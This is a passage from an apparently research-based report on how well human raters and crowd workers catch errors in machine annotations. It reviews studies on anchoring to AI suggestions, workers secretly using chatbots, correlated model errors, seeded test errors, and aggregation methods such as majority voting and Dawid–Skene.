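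GPT-4 also influenced which topics the experts considered. In an earlier stage, two of them drew up a list of 27 topics from scratch. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22 and reduced it to 12, mostly by grouping or removing topics. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which GPT-4 had missed.

There is less evidence on pay. Bansal and colleagues paid workers for each right answer on the reviews and added a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which workers could not reach by copying the AI because it was right only 84% of the time. Workers earned almost $16 an hour on average, but explanations still misled them on the beer reviews. Because everyone had the same incentives, the experiment does not show whether workers would have done worse with lower pay. Beck and colleagues did vary the incentive and found no consistent effect, but they tested only a small bonus that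 few could win. Nobody in either experiment had the fifty minutes per item that OpenAI's contractors had to test the comments, and that extra time may be why the contractors rejected more.

Whether raters catch an error seems to depend more on the kind of error than on their expertise or pay. The same workers caught most misspelt numbers in the emissions tables and missed most errors that required knowledge of the rules. Explanations misled people about beer reviews but not about book reviews, where mistakes were easier to see. Raters can see overlapping marks in a medical text, and a programmer can run code to test a comment about it, but there is no similar test for whether a paragraph is "about" civil society.

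The studies compared here also differed in many other ways. To separate the causes, a researcher would have to give experts and crowd workers the same annotations with planted errors, and vary the pay and the time allowed.

### A required first answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept a suggestion, including requiring them to give their own answer first. They analysed the answers of 199 Mechanical Turk workers, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates, and which ingredient with a similar flavour to use instead.

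A simulated AI recognised the ingredient with the most carbohydrates 75% of the time. When it failed, it suggested replacing a different ingredient, which had few carbohydrates. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. The others used one of three designs meant to make them think:

- Workers answered without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
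- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The next table gives workers' choices of which ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

| What workers saw | Right ingredient | The AI's wrong ingredient | Another wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | – |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| One of the three thinking designs | 27% | 48% | 26% |

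This experiment is much stronger evidence of deference than the emissions experiment because it included a comparison with no AI. About half of the workers found the right ingredient without AI, but only 8% did after seeing a wrong suggestion.

The thinking designs helped, but workers who used them still did much worse than those who had no AI. They were not significantly less likely than other workers with AI to copy its full answer, including the replacement (26% against 30%). The three designs also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that requiring a first answer works better than a short delay.

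Across the AI's right and wrong suggestions combined, workers chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with the thinking designs and 56% without them. With the thinking designs, they probably followed fewer good suggestions as well as fewer bad ones. Workers also found these designs more complex, and they tended to do worse on the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted most. The thinking designs seemed to help people who enjoy hard thinking more than they helped others, at least on the full answer.

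### Sources instead of arguments

Si and colleagues' results suggest that raters should see the evidence without the model's explanation. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, workers who read only the Wikipedia passages were right 54% of the time, compared with 35% for those who read only its explanation. Workers who saw both were right 43% of the time, which was not significantly better than with the explanation alone. They spent slightly longer than workers who saw only the passages, so they probably read some of the evidence, but the explanation still seems to have influenced them.

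Reading sources takes time, and it works only if the sources contain the answer. The passages included all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and workers did worse on the others.

Showing workers GPT-3.5's arguments for both sides raised accuracy to 56% when its single explanation would have been wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation would have been right. Workers had to decide which argument was better, and GPT-3.5 sometimes made up facts to support the wrong one. For a false claim that a baseball manager ranked third in career wins, it wrote one paragraph that put him third and another that correctly put him fifth. Bansal and colleagues highlighted the case for a second answer, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low, and neither version significantly improved accuracy.

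### Warnings and separate corrections

The easiest remedy is to warn raters. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, tested a warning with six analysts who assigned topics to passages from school improvement plans. Each analyst worked on some plans without help, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and an instruction to be sceptical of them because of anchoring.

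| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 55% | 73% | 71% |
| Cohen's kappa between analysts | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The warning barely changed analysts' agreement with the model. They worked fastest after seeing it, which suggests they weren't checking more carefully, but they did the plans with the warning last and may have sped up with practice. With six people, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

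Akter and colleagues found no significant differences in how often analysts assigned each of the 13 topics with and without the model's suggestions, and suggest that the analysts did not rely too heavily on the model. This test is not very sensitive to anchoring. An analyst could assign "attendance" to the same number of passages in both conditions but choose different passages because of the model's suggestions. The agreement figures are more direct evidence that the suggestions influenced the analysts.

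Beck and colleagues propose, but did not test, a different remedy for the extra work of rejecting a label. One group of workers would judge the machine's values, and another would correct the rejected ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who did not have to type a correction caught more errors but also rejected more correct values, so splitting the work this way would probably send the second group more labels that need no correction.

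## Careless workers, workers who use language models, and the checks against both

Some workers confirm wrong output because they read the machine's answer and find it convincing. Others click "yes" without looking, and some may give the item to a language model and report its verdict. The requester receives the same "yes" in each case, but the remedies differ. A clearer screen may help a worker misled by a fluent explanation, but not one who never reads the explanation.

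Suppose a program gets 100 of 1,000 labels wrong, and 50 of the errors are obvious and 50 are plausible. The rates in the next table are invented but realistic.

| Worker | Right labels accepted | Obvious errors accepted | Plausible errors accepted | Overall acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each item but is sometimes persuaded | 95% | 10% | 70% | 90% |
| Clicks without looking | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
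| Asks a language model | 97% | 2% | 70% | 91% |

A requester who saw only the acceptance rates might suspect the worker who doesn't look, but could not tell the other two apart. If the program were right 99% of the time, all three rates would be high.

Kay (2025) describes careless survey respondents who alternate between two neighbouring options, rather than repeating one, to avoid detection. Kay also cites a study in which so many Mechanical Turk workers answered carelessly that agreement with a statement correlated positively with agreement with its opposite. Estimates of how common such answers are vary widely. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, researcher Justin Sulik disputes a claim that bots produced 97% of one Mechanical Turk sample, and expects 5% to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform.

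### ChatGPT in a summarising task

The best-known estimate of language model use on Mechanical Turk comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around 1 June 2023, they paid workers $1 each to summarize a medical abstract in about 100 words. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers.

To detect machine-written summaries, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries that workers had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and on 320 that ChatGPT had written from the same instructions. The classifier was right 99% of the time in tests on summaries it had not seen. It rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be machine-written, and 15 (33%) at a stricter threshold of 98% probability. The published range of 33% to 46% comes from these two thresholds. With margins of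 error, the two estimates span 20% to 61%.

Veselovsky and colleagues also recorded keystrokes. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier rated all five as human at the stricter threshold. Most of the summaries it rated as synthetic shared little text with the abstract, so the workers who submitted them had probably not just pasted in parts of it.

The figure does not carry over directly to yes-or-no checks. Writing a summary takes a person several minutes and a chatbot a few seconds, but copying a photograph's label into a chatbot takes longer than clicking "yes". A worker who wants to save effort can click without looking at the photograph. The incentive to use a model is probably stronger when the worker has to read a long article before answering. Nobody can repeat the measurement on yes-or-no answers, because a click has no writing style for a classifier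 to examine.

The same summarising task produced similar results on Prolific. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that 33% to 35% of 168 workers used a language model in July 2023. In a second experiment with 720 workers, they estimated 28% without precautions and 16% when the instructions asked workers not to use a language model and the abstract was shown as an image, which made it harder to copy.

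### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent estimates for Prolific are lower, though they come from different tasks. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025, with written and multiple-choice questions. They flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every written answer, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%).

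The Mechanical Turk figure may include some people who were just careless, since 39% of that group said they had used AI and some could have ticked that answer at random. However, most of them had already been flagged for copying and pasting. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together, or one person may have been running several accounts.

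The survey had a multiple-choice comprehension question that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered correctly when the researchers tested them. Only 67% of suspected AI users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the other respondents. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves without much attention. If so, a yes-or-no verification task would have collected their own careless answers rather than the model's. But 41 of the 46 suspected users in this comparison came from Mechanical Turk and nearly all the other respondents came from Prolific, so the gap may reflect the difference between the platforms.

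*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar rate for Prolific. The study analysed keystrokes from 928 participants between May and July 2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text they could not have typed, despite measures to deter them. These participants did better than the others on the researchers' tasks, so excluding the lowest scorers would not have removed them.

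People report more use of language models when asked about their habits. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a third of some 800 Prolific users said they had used language models for written survey questions. This figure counts everyone who had ever done so, so it doesn't measure the share of answers in a typical survey that involve a language model.

A newer concern is the browser agent, a program that can read a web page and click the answers without a person copying anything. This removes the main reason to expect less model use on yes-or-no tasks. Two 2026 preprints reach different conclusions about how common agents are:

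- *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like those of old-fashioned scripted bots than those of language models.
- *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Only 2.4% of people tested in person failed.

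Prolific funded the study with the lower estimates and built the detection tool it used. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, but the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outside researchers cannot check it. Some of the online failures behind the higher estimates could be carelessness, since people tested in person may pay more attention than people at home.

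### When one model confirms another

If a worker asks a chatbot whether GPT-4's label is right and submits its answer, the researcher pays for a model's output and records it as a human judgment. At worst, the chatbot runs on the same model that produced the label and repeats the mistake.

A different model helps less than it would if models made errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them.

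Suppose a first model gets 200 of 1,000 such questions wrong, and a second model also gets 120 of those 200 wrong. At the average rate, the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first on 72 of the 120. A worker who confirms an answer whenever the second model agrees would accept 36% of the first model's errors, compared with 20% if the wrong answers coincided only by chance.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underestimated stronger models because they marked right answers wrong when their own answers were mistaken. Workers who secretly rely on an older model could therefore give a better model's annotations a low acceptance rate.

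Asking more models has limited value for the same reason. In a test of ten models used as judges, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between two judges' errors. With *k* judges and an average correlation of *r*, the usual formula for the number of independent judges they are worth is:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

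For these ten judges, that is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. If three workers copy the same answer from the same chatbot, *r* is 1 and their votes count as one.

### A study that rejected half of its submissions

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) found in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* that a requester could receive a lot of poor work even after taking precautions. They used language models, mainly GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, to look for wrong labels in four existing datasets. Each item paired a source text with a statement, and a label recorded whether the statement was consistent with the source. In one item, the source mentioned David and "his twin Charles" and the statement mentioned "his twin father Charles", but the original label was "consistent".

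Two of the researchers judged the items where the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either answer. They concluded that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset.

For comparison, three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of 400 items from scratch, without seeing the models' answers. They had to choose "consistent" or "inconsistent", rate their confidence and write a short reason. Nahum and colleagues disabled copying to discourage chatbot use. They admitted only workers who were in one of three English-speaking countries and had at least 50 approved HITs and an approval rate of at least 97%.

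The researchers read every submission and rejected 1,163 of 2,363, or 49.2%. Some workers gave no meaningful reason for their answers, repeated one reason for different items, or copied their reasons from the text. Others gave reasons that contradicted their answers. The researchers put items with rejected submissions back on the site until each had three approved answers, which took about five rounds.

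The approved answers were still poor. Agreement between workers was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07. Of the items that all three workers called consistent, 38% were labeled "inconsistent" in both the original dataset and the corrected version. The written reasons helped the researchers find the worst submissions, but a plausible reason did not mean that the worker had compared the texts carefully.

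The rejection rate is not an estimate of how many workers used a model, because many of the reasons for rejection suggest carelessness, and a chatbot would probably have written a better explanation. The researchers also deliberately chose ordinary workers with little screening, so the result does not apply to crowds that a requester has tested and trained.

### What each check can detect

Requesters have several checks to choose from, and most of them are better at finding workers who don't look than workers who are persuaded.

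| Check | Worker who does not look | Worker who asks a model | Worker who reads but is persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval record | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Attention question | Often | Rarely | No |
| Time log | If very fast | Rarely | No |
| Written reason | Often | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Obvious seeded error | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Plausible seeded error | Yes | If the model misses it too | Yes |

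### Qualifications and their cost to workers

Requesters on Mechanical Turk could require a minimum number of approved HITs as well as a minimum approval rate. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, points out that this shifts part of the cost of quality control to workers. New workers could not take most of the better-paid tasks until they had completed thousands of others, many for very low pay.

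Requesters commonly required workers to have 5,000 approved HITs. From workers' posts on Reddit, Kummerfeld estimates that reaching this number took about two and a quarter months, or nearly 200 hours at 20 hours a week. The estimate is rough because it is the median of a few posts, which ranged from a month to a year. Workers were paid for these HITs, though poorly. They do unpaid work when a requester puts screening questions at the start of a task and sends away those who fail.

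Kummerfeld also tested whether such high thresholds were necessary. Workers in 15 groups, which differed in approval rate and number of approved HITs, did one of two language tasks. In the harder task, they marked every mention of two people or things in a news text. Fewer than a quarter of the workers with approval rates below 99% did the harder task well. Among those at 99% or above, workers with more approved HITs did better, but a minimum of 2,500 seemed to work about as well as 5,000. The groups had at most 15 workers each, so small differences between them mean little.

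By this evidence, the 97% minimum approval rate in Nahum and colleagues' study was too low. Even a higher minimum was not enough by 2025. Xu and Malkin required a rate above 98% and still flagged most of their Mechanical Turk participants. An approval rate shows only that earlier requesters accepted the work, and many of them may not have checked it.

A fairer method is to pay a broad group for a short trial task, then invite those who do well to the main one. Kummerfeld recommends combining this with a low threshold for approved HITs. The trial also gives the requester evidence specific to the task, and it works on platforms that have no equivalent of the HIT count.

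### Attention questions, activity logs and written reasons

An attention question has an obvious answer. For example, the worker may be instructed to choose the third option. These questions can catch people who are not reading the screen, but language models pass them easily. A worker can also answer one correctly and still ignore the annotation.

Free-text questions may reveal more. Xu and Malkin asked "What's the shape of a red ball?" Most suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", and most others wrote "round" or "circle". About 41% of suspected users wrote more than one word, compared with 6% of the others. A requester could add one such question to a yes-or-no task at little cost, but should not reject anyone for writing "sphere". The pattern may also disappear as models change.

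Time logs help find answers submitted too quickly for the worker to have read the item. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers with crowdsourcing experience reported seeing AI-written answers, and 28 of those 44 treated unusually fast completion as a sign. But speed is a poor sign of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes and the others just over six, though the difference was not statistically significant.

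Completion time is no better at identifying annotators persuaded by a model's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators readily adopted GPT-4's suggestions but worked no faster with them. Even the rejected submissions in Nahum and colleagues' study were not especially quick. Approved submissions averaged three minutes and all submissions two minutes and 20 seconds, so the rejected ones must have averaged about one minute and 40 seconds.

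A web page can also log copying, pasting and switching between tabs. Pasting was one of the most useful signs in the survey studies, but a worker who answers by clicking "yes" has nothing to paste. The requester can still see that a worker copied the item's text, although the worker may have had another reason to copy it, such as looking up a word. Tab switching alone produced many false alarms and missed many suspected language model users in Xu and Malkin's data.

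Requesters who block copying lose this evidence, as Veselovsky and colleagues warn in their Prolific study. Blocking can also lead workers to give useless answers instead. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave such answers, for example "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Keystroke data was missing for another 14%, who may have switched off the code that recorded it.

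Written reasons take longer to collect and somebody has to read them, but they can show why a worker accepted an annotation. They may reveal that the worker misunderstood a rule, for example, which a time log would not. But they also turn a yes-or-no check into a writing task, and the highest estimates of AI use come from writing tasks. A requester can limit this risk by asking the worker to click on the sentence that supports the answer instead.

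### Estimating false acceptance with seeded errors

Seeded errors test what the requester actually wants to know, which is whether workers reject wrong annotations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Experts check a set of machine annotations and keep those with a certain answer.
2. The requester takes wrong annotations from this set, or makes some by altering right ones, and mixes them with the ordinary items.
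3. Workers judge everything on the same screen, without knowing which items are tests.
4. For each worker, the requester divides the number of seeded errors accepted by the number shown. The result is an estimate of that worker's false acceptance rate.

Workers should also see annotations known to be correct, because someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score on the errors. For the emissions tables, each test set would need both misspelt numbers and values that broke a rule, since workers caught 82% of the misspelt numbers and 31% of the rule-breaking values. *Crowdsourcing with Fairness, Diversity and Budget Constraints* (2018) makes the same point about test questions in general, that a requester has to test a worker on every type of item to estimate the worker's accuracy on each.

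Test items must look like the other items. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a mathematical model of a company and a paid annotator to derive two requirements for test questions: their answers should be highly certain, and their format should match that of the ordinary questions. In their experiment on Prolific, questions chosen this way revealed annotators' behaviour better than standard attention questions did. The two requirements are hard to satisfy together in verification, because the errors with the most certain answers are often the easiest to spot.

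A usable estimate of how often a single worker accepts errors requires more seeded errors than most requesters would expect. The next table shows the 95% confidence interval for a worker who accepts half of them.

| Seeded errors shown | Accepted | 95% interval for the false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 24% to 76% |
| 30 | 15 | 33% to 67% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 200 | 45% to 55% |

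About a hundred test questions are therefore needed to estimate one worker's rate to within 10 percentage points, and a hundred of each type if the requester wants separate rates. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For someone who checks 400 annotations, that is 20 questions. If the worker accepted half of them, the interval would be 30% to 70%. The rule comes from research on estimating quantities such as prices, where the aim was a good combined answer rather than a precise score for each person.

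Far fewer errors are enough to find workers who don't look. Suppose the requester shows each worker ten obvious errors and excludes anyone who catches two or fewer. A worker who accepts 95% of annotations at random would be excluded 99% of the time, while one who catches 82% of obvious errors would almost never be excluded. If the ten errors were of a type that attentive workers catch only 31% of the time, the rule would exclude 36% of attentive workers.

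It makes sense to use obvious errors to exclude careless workers and realistic ones to measure the false acceptance rate of those who remain. The requester can pool the remaining workers' answers to estimate their average rate, which the formula for the machine's accuracy requires. If twenty workers each see ten different seeded errors, their 200 answers are enough to estimate that average to within about 7 percentage points, provided the errors are a fair sample of the program's mistakes.

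Requesters can also be too quick to exclude workers. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) notes that a worker who gets one of a few tasks wrong may just have been unlucky, and that a requester who dismisses good workers gets a bad reputation and has trouble attracting others.

Workers may recognise test items if the requester reuses a small set, and they can warn one another. Seeding errors also makes them more frequent. If a program is wrong 2% of the time and seeded errors raise the rate workers see to 12%, workers may become more watchful, which would make the measured false acceptance rate too low.

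### Majority voting and the errors most workers miss

Once several workers have checked each annotation, the requester has to combine their answers. The simplest method is to accept the majority answer, but the majority will probably miss any error that each worker is more likely to miss than to catch.

In the emissions experiment, workers accepted 69% of values that broke a rule. If three such workers judge the same value independently, all three accept it 33% of the time (0.69³), and exactly two accept it 44% of the time (3 × 0.69² × 0.31). The majority therefore accepts the error 77% of the time, compared with 69% for a single worker, and adding more workers raises the rate further.

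| Number of workers | Majority misses a misspelt number | Majority misses a broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 69% |
| 3 | 9% | 77% |
| 5 | 4% | 82% |
| 7 | 2% | 86% |

A requester who averaged the two types of error might see only that adding workers reduced the total number of missed errors, and not that one type made up a growing share of those that remained.

If the requester instead sent an expert every annotation that at least one of three workers rejected, only 33% of the broken rules would go undetected, but the expert would also have to review many correct annotations.

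### The Dawid–Skene model

Majority voting gives a careless worker as much influence as a careful one. In 1979, Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to weight workers, originally for reconciling patients' recorded answers. Their model gives each worker a confusion matrix, a table of how often the worker gives each answer for each true label. For yes-or-no checks, the matrix reduces to two numbers, the share of right annotations and the share of wrong annotations that the worker accepts.

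The requester usually knows neither these numbers nor the true labels, so the method estimates both together. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of short videos labelled for emotions such as boredom, describes the procedure in four steps:

1. Estimate the right answer for each item from the workers' labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each worker's labels with these answers to estimate the worker's error rates.
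3. Estimate the right answers again, now taking each worker's error rates into account.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle or a set number of rounds is over.

Suppose 90% of a program's annotations are right. A careful worker accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, and two lenient workers each accept 99% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. The careful worker rejects an annotation that both lenient workers accept. The probability that an annotation is right and gets these answers is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.044, and the probability that it is wrong and gets them is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.073. Given these answers, the probability that the annotation is right is 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.073), or 38%, so the model rejects it, although a majority vote would have accepted it.

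This calculation multiplies the workers' probabilities, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent once the true label is known. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this independence the model's key assumption and acknowledges that it simplifies reality. The assumption fails when workers find the same errors plausible or copy from the same chatbot.

The method can then reward the wrong people. Suppose three workers check 1,000 annotations, of which 50 contain obvious errors and 50 contain plausible ones. Two workers catch only the obvious errors. The third also catches 40 of the plausible ones. None of the three rejects a correct annotation.

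| | Truly correct answers | Answers that match the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two weaker workers | 950 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| The best worker | 990 of 1,000 | 960 of 1,000 |

The procedure starts from the majority vote, so it counts the best worker's 40 extra rejections as mistakes. It rates the other two workers as perfect, so further rounds change nothing. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) describes this use of agreement between workers as "a popularity contest for labels".

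Seeded errors can correct this if some of them are plausible. The requester fixes the true labels of the seeded items in advance, and the procedure estimates only the rest. The best worker's rejections of seeded errors then count as correct, and the two weaker workers lose their perfect scores.

### Scoring what workers add to the model's answer

A different approach measures whether workers' answers contain anything that a language model's do not. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), the requester first labels the items with a model. Among items that the model gave the same label, the method compares how often two workers agree on the same item with how often their answers match on different items. Workers who have read the items should agree more often on the same item, while those who answer at random, always give the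 same answer or copy the model should score close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on existing labels from Mechanical Turk and Prolific by replacing some workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, making up at most a fifth of all workers, while others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. On the Prolific data, where people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, a real worker scored higher than a simulated cheat 85% of the time under the new method, compared with 68% under the Dawid–Skene model. The advantage was smaller on the Mechanical Turk data, and the Dawid–Skene model often did better when none of the cheats copied a language model. The new method also depends on the requester choosing a model similar to the one the workers use.

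In dependent verification, the requester could use the machine annotation as the model's label. A worker who read every item carefully but always accepted the machine annotation would then score about as low as one who simply copied it. The score would fairly measure how much the worker's answers had added, but it would be a poor reason to withhold payment.
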